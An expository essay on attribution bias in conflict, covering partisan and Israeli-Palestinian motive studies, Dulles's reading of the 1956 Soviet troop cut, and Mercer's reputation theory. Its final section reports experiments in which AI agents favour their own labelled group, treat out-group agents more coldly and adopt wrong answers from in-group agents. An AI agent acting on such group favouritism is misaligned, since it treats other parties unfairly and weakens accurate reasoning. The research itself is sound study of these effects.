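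The vignette studies of religious and ethnic groups have no such standard. David Cavendish of Ballymena Grammar School is fictional, so there is no fact about whether he splashed a boy on purpose. The researchers can show that people explain the same act differently when someone from a different group does it, but the woman with the spilled drink does this too without reasoning badly. To demonstrate an error, they would also need to know whether participants' beliefs about the groups were accurate, which the studies did not measure.

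Finchilescu sets out further objections to treating internal explanations as mistakes. Some critics doubt that situational explanations are generally more accurate, and argue that people are as likely to wrongly blame circumstances as character. Internal and situational explanations also overlap. "Jack bought the house because it was secluded" mentions only the house, but implies that Jack likes privacy. When people rate the two kinds of explanation separately, a high rating for one does not reliably go with a low rating for the other. Correlations range from −0.14 to −0.7 across studies. Someone who blames an attacker's character may therefore also accept that he was under pressure.

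A researcher can sometimes show that someone is wrong without knowing the true cause. In the study of violence in Ambon, Christians and Muslims each blamed character more for the other side's violence than for their own side's. These views contradict each other, so at least one group was mistaken. The study's results do not show which, and a mistaken group may still have reasoned carefully from what its members had seen and heard.

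## How beliefs about the other side's motives block compromise

People act on what they believe, so a mistaken explanation of the other side's violence can prolong a conflict as much as a correct one. Someone who thinks the other side wants to hurt her has little reason to offer it a compromise.

The woman's belief that the rival supporter was hostile rose from 0.30 to 0.77 when he knocked over her drink, but it could have been an accident that he didn't notice. In that case, she wrongly thinks he did it on purpose, sees no point in talking to him, and angrily throws the rest of the drink at him. If he began with the same opinion of her club as she had of his, he now has at least as much reason to think she is hostile, since people seldom throw drinks by accident. He shoves her, and her belief that he is hostile rises to at least 0.96. Each now has strong evidence that the other is hostile,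 though neither wanted a fight.

The same cycle can run between groups. Researchers have tested some of its links better than others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Seeing hostile intent makes people angry and afraid | Experiments on hostility to political opponents, but only correlations for fear |
| Seeing hostile intent makes negotiation look pointless | Correlations, and one experiment that raised optimism but had no clear effect on willingness to negotiate |
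| Angry or frightened people retaliate or strike first | Experiments, mostly on what violence people say they would accept |
| Retaliation convinces the other side that it was right | Nobody seems to have followed two real groups through the whole cycle |

Alam and Gill argue that blame is a hostile attitude that includes emotions such as resentment and disgust. It can make people want revenge or, if the anger is milder, want to change the offender's mind through respectful persuasion. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* (2024) supports the idea that explanations affect this anger. An exercise in historicist thinking, which means considering how people's pasts made them who they are, reduced hostility between American partisans. The other party had not changed, so hostility presumably fell because participants explained that party differently.

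### Love for one's own side, hatred for the other

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked people in two conflicts why each side fights. They first asked 285 Americans, about a fifth of them Republicans, to each rate how much either their own party or the other one was motivated by kindness towards its own people and by hatred of its opponents.

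They then surveyed representative samples of 497 Israelis by telephone and 1,266 Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza face to face. Interviewers asked why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7 for the Americans and 1 to 4 for the others.

| Who answered | Whose motives | Love for their own side | Hatred of the other side |
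|---|---|---|---|
| **US partisans** | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| | Other party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| **Israelis** | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| **Palestinians** | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

In all three samples, people said that their own side acted more out of love and the other side more out of hatred. Waytz and colleagues call this the motive attribution asymmetry. When interviewers asked people to choose one motive, 90% of Israelis said hatred was the main reason Palestinians supported the rockets, and 83% of Palestinians said the same about Israeli support for the bombing.

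Palestinians rated their own side's hatred almost as high as its love. Waytz and colleagues suggest that less powerful groups, which want to change their position, may find it more acceptable to express hatred.

Pettigrew's distinction between dispositional and situational explanations would miss this asymmetry, because love and hatred are both dispositional. An Israeli who says that Israelis act from love and Palestinians from hatred has given an internal explanation for both. The questions also offered only love and hatred, leaving out motives such as fear, revenge or land. Partisans have other low opinions of each other too. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* (2022), an American study, found that people see their opponents as unintelligent more than immoral.

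Waytz and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry. People mostly see their opponents during confrontations, when anger is on display, and seldom see them caring for family and friends. People may also want to believe that their own side is the loving one.

### Hatred and the willingness to negotiate

An enemy who fights out of love for his own people might accept a deal that keeps them safe, while one who fights out of hatred may want the other side's defeat more than any deal. To see whether people reason this way, Waytz and colleagues questioned another 498 Israelis, of whom 91% chose hatred over love as the typical Palestinian's motive. They also asked about a possible peace deal that included two states, an apology from each government for the wrongs it had done, and a vote by each people on the terms.

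Israelis who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and less likely to say they would vote for the deal (−0.15). They were more likely to think that Palestinians could never change (0.27). They were also less likely to think that Palestinians would respond to a freeze on Israeli settlement building with concessions of their own, rather than treat it as a victory and use it to prepare more attacks (−0.26).

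These relationships are weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that beliefs about Palestinian motives account for only about 5% of the variation in willingness to negotiate. In a supplementary analysis, Waytz and colleagues separated the two motives and found that Israelis who saw more hatred in Palestinians were less willing to negotiate (−0.32). Those who saw more love for Palestine were also slightly less willing (−0.11), perhaps because devoted patriots can look like hard bargainers too. Persuading Israelis that Palestinians love their country might therefore not make a deal any easier.

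The researchers asked some of these Israelis to imagine how a typical Palestinian saw the conflict, and others to imagine him caring for his family and feeling pain when a loved one dies. Neither exercise changed how much hatred they attributed to Palestinians.

In an experiment with 331 American partisans, Waytz and colleagues offered some participants $12 if their ratings of the other party's motives came closest to what its members had said about their own motives. Participants without this offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 out of 7 and its love at 3.89. The offer reversed this asymmetry, with participants rating the other party's hatred at 4.35 and its love at 4.70.

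The offer also made people more optimistic about reaching agreement, raising the average from 3.14 to 3.52, a small effect of 0.24 standard deviations. It had a similarly small effect in weakening the belief that the other party could never change. Willingness to negotiate rose a little, but not by a statistically significant amount. Perceived hatred was almost unrelated to willingness to negotiate in this sample (−0.05). The paper's title says the asymmetry drives intractable conflict, which is more than these results establish.

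Participants could also have given lower ratings of the other side's hatred without changing their minds, because the prize was for matching what the other side said about itself. A Democrat who believes that Republicans hate Democrats but would never admit it in a survey, for example, would have a reason to give a lower number. The rise in optimism suggests that some people did change their minds, but the experiment can't show how many.

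### Threat makes the other side look worse

Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, again found the asymmetry among Democrats and Republicans. They surveyed 635 people in December 2018 and 641 others in 2019, and questioned 500 of the second group again three months later. They also measured how threatened people felt by the other party, using 24 statements about matters such as its power and values.

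Hughes and Stewart subtracted each person's hatred rating from their love rating, which gives a score from −6 to 6. The table shows how much lower that score was among people who felt one standard deviation more threatened.

| Survey | Other party's motives | Own party's motives |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.17 points lower | No detectable difference |
| 2019 | 0.92 points lower | No detectable difference |
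| Three months later | 0.82 points lower | No detectable difference |

People who felt threatened thought worse of the other party's motives but no better of their own party's. Hughes and Stewart call this unusual, since much earlier research found that people mainly favour their own side rather than disparage the other, even when the groups are in conflict. They suggest this may be because supporters of the American parties dislike each other strongly and see their disagreements as moral.

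How threatened people felt in the first 2019 survey also predicted how they rated the other party's motives three months later, with a difference of 0.53 points. This is weaker evidence of cause than it sounds, because the analysis did not adjust for people's first ratings of those motives. Threat may have predicted the later ratings only because both opinions changed little. The two measures also overlap, since a person who believes that a party hates people like her will feel threatened by it. Hughes and Stewart did not register their predictions in advance, and they accept that showing threat is the cause would require changing how threatened people feel.

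### What people do when they can harm the other side

If opponents hate each other as much as they think, they should hurt each other when doing so costs nothing extra. Weisel and Böhm (2015) tested this in *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* with 395 fans of four German football clubs. They put the fans in groups of three from the same club, matched each group with another group of three, and gave each fan three options. They paid six randomly drawn participants according to the choices made.

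| Option | Effect on the fan's own group | Effect on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | The fan keeps €40 | None |
| Help | Each member gets €20 | None |
| Help and harm | Each member gets €20 | Each member loses €20 |

Most fans (56%) helped their own group without harming the other, while 23% chose to harm the other group, compared with 4–6% in earlier experiments with artificial groups. But fans facing a hated club were no more likely to choose harm than fans facing another group from their own club. Many who chose harm may simply have wanted to finish ahead.

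In another version of the game, the third option gave each member of the other group €20 instead of taking €20 from them. Fans could help both groups at no extra cost, but 35% helped only their own. Rivalry mattered a great deal in this version, and 60% of the fans who faced a strong rival refused to help it.

Weisel and Böhm repeated the experiment with 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's mainstream parties. Enmity between those parties again had no significant effect on harm, but it made students less willing to help. They treated supporters of the NPD, a far-right party whose morals they rejected, much more harshly. About half of the students who gave up money to help their own group also chose to harm NPD supporters. In the version where students could help the other side, 85% of those who gave up money for their own group refused to help NPD supporters. So harm became common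 only when students thought the other side was immoral, while ordinary rivalry mostly led them to withhold help.

In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict*, Weisel (2015) put 144 students in Jerusalem into artificial groups with names such as "circles" and "triangles". The students played two versions of a game, one in which they could help the other group and one in which they could harm it. Those who played the helping version first put less money into harming the other group afterwards. Playing the harming version first made no difference to how students behaved in the helping version.

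The restraint of German football fans does not prove that Israelis and Palestinians are wrong about each other, because the fans are not at war. But a minority can keep a conflict going. If 23% of people choose harm, and choose independently, a group of three will include at least one of them 54% of the time. The other group will then lose money, and its members may conclude that their opponents hate them, although most of those opponents chose not to hurt anyone.

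Most evidence on retaliation comes from what people say they would accept. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Americans judged a beating that followed a provocation. Democrats and Republicans both thought the same beating more justified when the victim supported the other party. Both also thought it more justified when the provocation was severe rather than mild, by nearly the same amount in each party. In Nafcha and Hertz's star-collecting game, players who struck first may have feared an attack or only wanted to win.

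### Telling people what the other side thinks

Researchers can test whether a mistaken belief matters by correcting it for people chosen at random. In *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts*, Lees and Cikara (2019) studied mistaken beliefs about how the other side will react to what one's own side does. They described proposals by one American party that would put the other at a disadvantage, such as making a governor from the other party disclose tax returns. Some people said how much they disliked a proposal by the other party. Others guessed how much the other party would dislike the same proposal if the parties were reversed.

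Lees and Cikara found that Democrats and Republicans both greatly overestimated how much the other party would dislike a proposal that benefited their own party. A sample of 536 people matched to the US population gave the same result, and people made the same mistake even when the parties were called only "Party A" and "Party B". When the proposal would benefit the other party, they found no sign that people misjudged that party's reaction. People who expected more dislike were also more likely to believe that the other party was deliberately obstructing the process.

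In the correction experiment, 1,122 people first guessed the other party's ratings. Some of them then saw the real averages, and everyone rated from 1 to 100 how deliberately obstructive the other party was being. Those who saw the real averages gave obstruction ratings about 4 points lower than those who did not, a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The correction lowered people's obstruction ratings by nearly 3 more points for every 10 points by which they had overestimated the other party's dislike.

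A week later, Lees and Cikara found no lasting effect. They could have missed a small one, because only 73% of the participants answered the follow-up and it asked about obstruction in general.

In *The general fault in our fault lines* (2021), Ruggeri, Većkalov and colleagues repeated the earlier work with 10,207 people in 26 countries. They asked about whatever division mattered locally, such as government and opposition parties, Israelis and Arabs, or supporters of closer ties with Europe and supporters of closer ties with Russia. People overestimated the other side's negative reactions in every country except Sudan.

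Ruggeri and colleagues then tested the correction in 10 of these countries and found a modest reduction in perceived obstruction. The correction again helped mainly the people who were most mistaken, and it weakened the link between mistaken beliefs and perceived obstruction by a little over a quarter. In some countries the difference was within the margin of error. For each country, the researchers had chosen the issue people were most mistaken about, which gave the correction its best chance of working.

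Other trials have corrected beliefs about dehumanisation and violence. *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame* describes experiments in which Americans learned that the other party dehumanised them less, or was less willing to use violence, than they had thought. They then dehumanised the other party less and supported partisan violence less. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* (2025) describes a study in which most Jews and Arabs opposed violence between their groups, but each group greatly underestimated the other's opposition. Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel who learned the other group's actual views became more opposed to violence themselves.

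In one American survey, people guessed that 38% of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when the true figure was 2.2%, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when the true figure was 6%. Correcting such mistakes made partisans less hostile, even though the corrections had nothing to do with motives.

### Cause, consequence or accurate belief

Hostile beliefs may be more a result of conflict than a cause of it. Years of rockets and bombing would give people on both sides reason to see hatred in each other and also to distrust negotiations. The survey of Israelis would then show the same correlations even if neither opinion affected the other. Lees and Cikara's scenarios give this some support, since people misjudged the other party only when the two parties were competing.

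The correction experiments show that beliefs have some effect, because participants were randomly assigned to see the true figures. But a change of 4 points in 100 is small, and beliefs about motives may matter much less than the things in dispute. Israelis who stopped seeing hatred in Palestinians' motives would still have to agree with them about Jerusalem and the borders. Conflict and hostile beliefs can also reinforce each other, as they did over the spilled drink. Correcting the beliefs would then help, but new violence could soon undo the correction.

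Some hostile beliefs also match what the other side reports about itself. Israelis rated Palestinian hatred at 3.27 out of 4, and Palestinians rated their own at 3.29. The two groups disagreed about Palestinian love, which Israelis rated at 2.23 and Palestinians at 3.34. Their ratings of Israelis differed mainly on hatred, which Palestinians put at 3.45 and Israelis at 2.30. These ratings don't settle who is right, because people may hide their own hatred or fail to recognise it. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not a mistake. Lees and Cikara likewise accept that some people may have played down how much they disliked the other party's proposals.

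The evidence from the United States is clearer, and suggests that people exaggerate a hostility that is real. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that Democrats and Republicans disliked each other equally, and that those who thought the other party had a worse view of their own tended to be more hostile. Guvensoy (2025) found that Black and White people in Britain, Turks and Kurds in Turkey, and Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland also tended to overestimate how badly the other group thought of them. People who had more positive contact with the other group judged its views more accurately, though judging them accurately may also make it easier to get on with the group.

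*Why partisans feel hated* (2024) shows that American partisans exaggerate how much the other party dislikes them, but that the real dislike is still strong. On a scale from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), each party gave the other an average of between 18 and 22, yet most people thought the other party liked theirs even less. A Democrat who had guessed 5 would learn from an accurate correction that Republicans dislike Democrats less than she feared, but still a great deal.

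## How rival states read each other's threats and concessions

Researchers could correct partisans' beliefs about the other party with survey results, but a government has no trustworthy survey of a rival's leaders. Its officials have to infer what the rival wants from actions such as moving troops, signing treaties or giving way in a dispute, and they explain each action much as the woman explained her spilled drink.

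### The Soviet troop cut of 1956

In May 1956 the Soviet government announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, on top of a cut of 640,000 announced the previous August. In *No Possibility of War*, a June news report from Papers Past, the Soviet prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, says that nobody was likely to start a war and that he hoped the West would follow the Soviet example.

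American officials had not expected a large Soviet troop cut. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021), an archival study, describes a meeting that January at which John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called troop reductions the hardest part of any disarmament plan. Western governments regularly cited the Soviet Union's huge army, its main advantage in Europe, as evidence of aggressive intent, so a large cut should have counted as evidence of the opposite.

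The officials found other explanations for the Soviet troop cut. Dulles said Soviet industry and agriculture needed the men, and that the cut was meant to turn West Germans against rearming. Intelligence analysts thought Soviet forces were becoming more effective for nuclear war. According to *Pre-press conference briefings* (1956), Eisenhower said the Soviets were only adopting a "new look" that the United States had adopted a couple of years earlier, meaning his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and keeping a smaller army.

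A newspaper editorial in Taiwan Today's digest *Soviet Arms Maneuver* (1956) repeats Dulles's remark that he would rather have the Russians on guard duty than making atomic bombs. On this view, sending soldiers home could make the Soviet Union more dangerous.

### Holsti's study of Dulles

Ole Holsti, an American political scientist, used Dulles to study how a leader's beliefs affect what he sees. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) distinguishes a person's belief system, their whole view of the world, from an image, which is one part of it, such as their view of a particular country. Holsti argues that leaders act on their images, whether or not these match reality.

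Holsti worked mainly from Dulles's public statements as secretary of state. He extracted the statements that evaluated the Soviet Union and coded them on four scales:

- whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile
- whether the country was strong or weak
- whether its policies were succeeding or failing
- whether the Soviet Union was good or bad in general

Holsti tracked Dulles's judgements of the Soviet Union over time. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but his general opinion of it hardly improved. Dulles noticed the friendlier behaviour but attributed it to weakness.

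How officials explain a rival's concession affects what their government does next. An official who thinks pressure forced the concession has a reason to keep up the pressure, while one who thinks the rival wants better relations has a reason to offer something in return. In his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1956), Eisenhower welcomed the Soviet troop cut but doubted that such cuts would do much to remove fear.

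### The inherent bad faith image

Someone with an inherent bad faith image of an adversary assumes that it is hostile by nature, and so interprets any friendly act as a trick or a sign of weakness. The table uses explanations from Bowen's account to show how several kinds of Soviet conduct could fit such an image.

| Soviet conduct | American explanation |
|---|---|
| Kept a huge army | It had aggressive intentions. |
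| Negotiated at Geneva in 1955 | Dulles saw its position there as a sign of weakness. |
| Cut the army in 1956 | Dulles blamed economic strain and saw a ploy against West German rearmament. |
| Invaded Hungary in 1956 | Dulles thought the need for force showed that communism was declining. |

Each explanation of a friendly Soviet act is plausible by itself, but together they leave the Soviet Union no way to earn a better opinion. In Bayesian terms, the observer treats every friendly act as equally likely from a hostile state and a benign one, so such acts can't change his estimate of which he faces.

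*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds that in his public arguments, including those about Soviet disarmament efforts, Dulles credited good outcomes to his own policy and blamed bad ones on things he could not control. He could therefore present even events that seemed to contradict the policy as support for it.

Officials can discount evidence that contradicts a favoured view without noticing. Webb (1969), in *Individual and Organizational Forces Influencing the Interpretation of Indicators*, a review for the American defence department, lists ways people do this. They may ignore the evidence, distrust its source, play down its importance or decide that it is really about something else. American officials did the last three in response to a Soviet troop cut in 1956. They doubted the Soviet figures, said that manpower mattered little because Moscow could quickly recall trained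 men, and treated the cut as modernisation. Webb adds that such habits usually serve people well, because next month will probably resemble this one. They do the most damage when something has really changed.

### Whether Dulles was wrong

Dulles had some good reasons for his view. In November 1955, six months before the announcement, he had already said that military spending was too great a burden for the Soviet Union and that its leaders might cut it without any agreement. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that arms spending was forcing him to postpone other tasks.

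Nobody in the West could check the Soviet troop figures. *The Economist* calculated in an editorial, reprinted by Taiwan Today, that if all the figures were true, between 500,000 and 700,000 men would soon be guarding everything from Vladivostok to the Elbe, a smaller force than Britain's.

Bowen argues that the cut was nevertheless sincere. Khrushchev believed that nuclear weapons had made a huge army unnecessary and that a smaller one would frighten the West less. He wanted the men and money for the economy, but the labour shortage was not bad enough to compel the cut, and he could have found politically safer measures. Soviet documents also show that the army eventually shrank by more than he had announced.

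An economic motive does not rule out a peaceful one, and if Dulles made a mistake, it was to assume that it did. Eisenhower also cut his army partly to save money, from 1.5 million soldiers after the Korean War to 1.1 million by 1955, and did not regard this as a sign of bad faith.

Dulles's private views may have been less rigid than his public ones. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation Among the Secretary of State* (1956) records him telling two cabinet colleagues in April that he doubted the Soviet Union would make another attack like the one on South Korea, because it was now too committed to non-violence. Ullrich concludes in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Dulles and Eisenhower changed their view of the Soviet Union, though not until 1956. Holsti relied on public statements, which may exaggerate a secretary of state's suspicion because he also uses them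 to hold an alliance together and persuade Congress to pay for weapons.

But the April memorandum is consistent with Holsti's main finding, because Dulles could expect less violence from Soviet leaders and still think that only their weakness or Western firmness restrained them. The evidence against Dulles also covers only one man's view of one adversary. Several of the newspapers in the digest reached the same conclusions, so his personal beliefs cannot be the whole explanation.

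### Mercer's theory of reputation

Governments also watch whether other states stand firm under threat to judge their resolve, meaning their willingness to risk war to get what they want. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, defines a reputation as other people's shared view of an actor's character, based on its past actions. Deterrence theorists, who study how threats prevent attacks, have traditionally argued that a state that backs down once will look weak and invite more challenges. Leaders have sometimes fought wars over places of little value partly for this reason.

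Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), used attribution research to challenge this. His argument runs as follows:

1. A state's past behaviour gives it a reputation only if observers explain that behaviour by its character. If they explain it by circumstances, they have no reason to expect the same next time.
2. Observers tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they welcome by circumstances.
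3. An observer dislikes it when an adversary stands firm and welcomes it when the adversary backs down. With an ally, the preferences are the other way round.
4. Adversaries can therefore gain a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for weakness, while allies can gain a reputation for weakness but hardly ever one for resolve.

| | Stands firm | Backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary** | Unwelcome: "They are determined people." | Welcome: "They had no choice this time." |
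| **Ally** | Welcome: "It suited them to help." | Unwelcome: "They are unreliable." |

Mercer concludes that a reputation for resolve is not worth fighting for. He argues that a government's adversaries would not think it weak for backing down, and that its allies would attribute its firmness to circumstances if it fought.

The top row of the table closely resembles Pettigrew's claims about out-groups, but the bottom row does not fit the usual in-group pattern. In-group favouritism should lead observers to excuse an ally's failure, but Mercer expects them to blame the ally's character. In his theory, how observers explain an act depends on whether it suits them, not on which group the actor belongs to. The two approaches could agree only if governments see their allies as useful outsiders.

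Mercer tested his theory against deterrence theory in the crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911 and over Bosnia in 1908–09. He found that leaders generally explained an adversary's retreat by the circumstances of the crisis, so retreats did not give adversaries a reputation for weakness.

The Bosnian crisis shows why Mercer's theory is appealing and why it is hard to test. In 1909 Russia gave way when Germany backed Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. A rival who put this down to Russia's recent defeat by Japan would not have expected Russia to give way again once its army had recovered, and in 1914 Russia did not. But Russia really had been weak in 1909, so an unbiased observer would have given the same explanation. The explanation alone therefore does not show the bias Mercer describes.

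### Objections and replies

Mercer's argument assumes that only explanations based on character help people predict behaviour, but explanations based on circumstances can too. If a government decides that its rival backed down because the rival cared little about the disputed territory, it can reasonably expect the rival to back down over that territory again, without judging the rival cowardly.

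Studies of crises may also miss the cases in which reputation matters most. If a state has a strong reputation for resolve, others may never challenge it, so there is no crisis to study. If its reputation is weak, the effect may appear in how often others challenge it rather than in what they say once a crisis has begun.

Researchers disagree about how much a state's past behaviour affects how its rivals judge it. Ted Hopf found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in less important regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. Daryl Press, who studied the European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War, found no evidence that Nazi or American leaders relied on their opponents' past actions. Paul Huth argued in 1997 that reputations probably carry over when the earlier act took place in the same region or involved the same adversary. Harvey and Mitton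 go further, arguing from American conduct in Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq that leaders consider past crises and that some reputations are worth fighting for.

Hopf and Press support Mercer's advice more than his psychology. If leaders ignore an opponent's record, an adversary that stands firm should not gain a reputation for resolve, but Mercer predicts that it will. The evidence that leaders care deeply about their own reputations is a weak reply to Mercer, because they may fear a loss of standing that nobody else would notice.

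### When officials changed their minds

Bowen studied nine occasions during the Cold War when the Soviet Union tried to reassure the United States. American officials recognised five of the signals as genuine and misjudged four, three of them in 1955 and 1956. The cases show that American officials could see a Soviet concession as sincere, but not how often they did so in general, because Bowen chose the cases to test his theory.

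He argues that officials believe a concession when they can see the other leader risking his own position to make it. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced another cut of 1.2 million troops, including 250,000 officers, and American officials recognised that he was taking on his own military. They accepted the cut as a genuine signal but still worried about Soviet intentions. Eisenhower was still president, but Dulles had died in 1959, so a change of personnel may explain part of the difference.

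The Soviet troop cut of 1988 had a similarly limited effect. Officials accepted that Mikhail Gorbachev meant it, but feared that hardliners would overthrow him and reverse it, so they did not revise their view of Soviet intentions. This resembles Pettigrew's "not like the rest of them", because officials credited Gorbachev but not the Soviet state. Their fear was reasonable, however, since hardliners attempted a coup in 1991.

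Advisers in the same government also explained the same conduct differently. In the late 1970s Cyrus Vance, President Carter's secretary of state, thought that much Soviet behavior was a reaction to American policy. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, saw Soviet involvement in Ethiopia as part of a larger design. The Soviet foreign minister had made substantial concessions on nuclear weapons in September 1977, but by 1978 some in the administration suggested that a weak economy had made Moscow desperate for a deal, much as Dulles had suggested in 1956. Carter still signed the arms treaty in 1979.

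Yarhi-Milo, who studies how governments judge their adversaries' intentions, notes that little research has examined which signs leaders and intelligence agencies actually use. Without such studies, researchers cannot easily tell whether Vance and Brzezinski weighed the same evidence differently or looked at different evidence.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can come to fear each other even if neither wants a war. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) analyses how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. Suppose a government buys tanks because it is afraid of its neighbour. The neighbour sees the tanks but does not know they were bought out of fear, so it buys tanks too. The first government then feels less safe and buys more. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* uses the term "spiral model" for this process, in which states that want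 only security end up competing.

Two states can fall into a security dilemma even if neither government is biased. A careful official who cannot tell whether a neighbouring state is frightened or aggressive may buy tanks to be safe. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The Soviet troop cut of 1956 was hard to interpret partly because a smaller army with more nuclear weapons could have been preparing for either attack or defence.

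Attribution bias makes the spiral worse. Richter, drawing on Jervis, describes leaders who see their own actions as responses to circumstances and a rival's as signs of a hostile disposition. A government that buys tanks out of fear assumes that its neighbour knows this. It therefore cannot explain the neighbour's tanks as a response to its own, and concludes that the neighbour is planning an attack. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders were alarmed by talk of placing American nuclear warheads in Europe and by the possibility of a nuclear-armed West Germany. According to Bowen, many in the Eisenhower administration did not see how threatening their own actions could look.

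The bias also makes it harder for concessions to reduce fear. If a neighbour sold some tanks, a frightened but unbiased government might relax, whereas a biased one might decide that the neighbour had run out of money. Richter argues that the American and Soviet governments both believed that accommodation would encourage the other side to demand more, which hampered negotiations. Both spent heavily on defence and fought long wars in places of doubtful importance.

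Jervis was more critical of the spiral theorists of the day in an earlier paper, *Hypotheses on Misperception*. He objected that they assumed the Soviet Union was content with the status quo, offered few historical cases that fitted their theory, and applied findings about individuals too readily to states. He also argued that fitting new information to existing beliefs is not necessarily irrational. If a rival does intend to expand, suspicious officials are right, and a government that disarms to reassure that rival may lose territory.

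## Whether AI agents treat other developers' agents as an out-group

An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, often alongside other agents, some of which may come from another company. For example, a manufacturer might use an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to buy parts from a supplier whose agent runs on OpenAI's GPT. Neither agent can see the other's instructions, so each has to guess the other's intentions from its actions, much as an official does when watching a rival state.

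If AI agents sorted each other into groups, they might do it by developer or by lineage, meaning models that share a developer and descend from the same earlier models or training. Whether this could lead to a bias like Pettigrew's depends on whether agents favour a group that differs only by a label, whether a developer's name works as that label, and whether favouring one group leads to hostility towards others. Researchers have good evidence that agents favour a labelled group, weaker evidence about developers' names, and hardly any evidence of hostility.

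### Groups that differ only by a label

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, gave AI agents a version of the task in which Tajfel's schoolboys shared out money. They put 64 agents into two groups and had each agent divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from the best for one recipient to the best for the other. An unbiased agent should choose near the middle. The agents did so when both recipients belonged to the same group, but their choices shifted towards their own group when the recipients came from different groups.

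The shift vanished when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human. They suggest that the models learned favouritism from human writing, and that a separate norm of treating people fairly overrides it. The points task does not test this explanation. The training data may also have included descriptions of Tajfel's experiments, and the models may have reproduced the result, much as critics suspected his schoolboy participants of doing what the experimenter seemed to want.

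Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, found favouritism in a task less like Tajfel's. Lee simulated 20 agents over 500 turns, with half labelled "Kappa" and half "Tilon". On each turn, one agent met another at random and chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, do something neutral, criticise it, or gossip to it about a third agent. The simulation also scored each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1. Scores started at 0.5 and changed with each friendly or hostile act.

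Lee ran the simulation with six small open models. All six favoured their own group when the prompts showed group labels, but none did when the labels were hidden. With labels shown, the average gap in trust between the two groups ranged from 0.014 to 0.100. Lee's rules for updating trust partly determine the size of these gaps, so the agents' choices are better evidence. Agents running on Qwen3, the most biased model, chose the neutral act about 30 percentage points more often with agents from the other group than with agents from their own. Compliments and cooperation were each about 15 points less common.

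The prompts in this version repeated the labels up to 21 times per turn. When Lee showed only the labels of the two agents that were meeting, 34% to 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model.

Group membership can also affect which claims an agent accepts. In *Truth or Tribe* (2026), researchers gave models characters to play and showed them a wrong answer from another agent. The models adopted the answer more often when it came from an agent in their own group than when the same answer came from an outsider. This held for three models on six sets of questions. The groups were based on the assigned characters, so the experiment did not test whether models trust other models from the same developer.

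### Naming the other agent

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested a model's own name. They paired OpenAI's GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Alibaba's Qwen3, in a game of 20 rounds. In each round, both players received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player who contributed *C* points when the two players together contributed *T* ended the round with:

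(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

Each point in the pool returns 0.8 points to the player who gave it, so a player always earns more by keeping its points. But each player gets 10 points if both keep everything and 16 if both contribute everything. If one contributes 8 and the other contributes 2, the first gets 10 and the second gets 16.

Long and Teplica told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing a copy of itself. They also instructed the models to put collective welfare first, maximise their own payoff, or just follow the rules. The table gives the change in average contribution per round when a model was told it was playing itself. Both players had the same instructions.

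| Instructions | Version | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective welfare** | Original | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| | Reworded | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| **Rules only** | Original | +0.51 | +0.47 | +0.19 | +0.11 |
| | Reworded | +0.30 | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.40 |
| **Own payoff** | Original | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
| | Reworded | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

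If models treated a copy as an in-group member, they should have given it more under any instructions. In the original version, they gave it more when told to maximise their own payoff but less when told to serve the common good. Long and Teplica suspect that the models were reacting to what they expected an equally capable opponent to do. A selfish player with no loyalty to a copy might still contribute more to it because it expects the copy to reason the same way.

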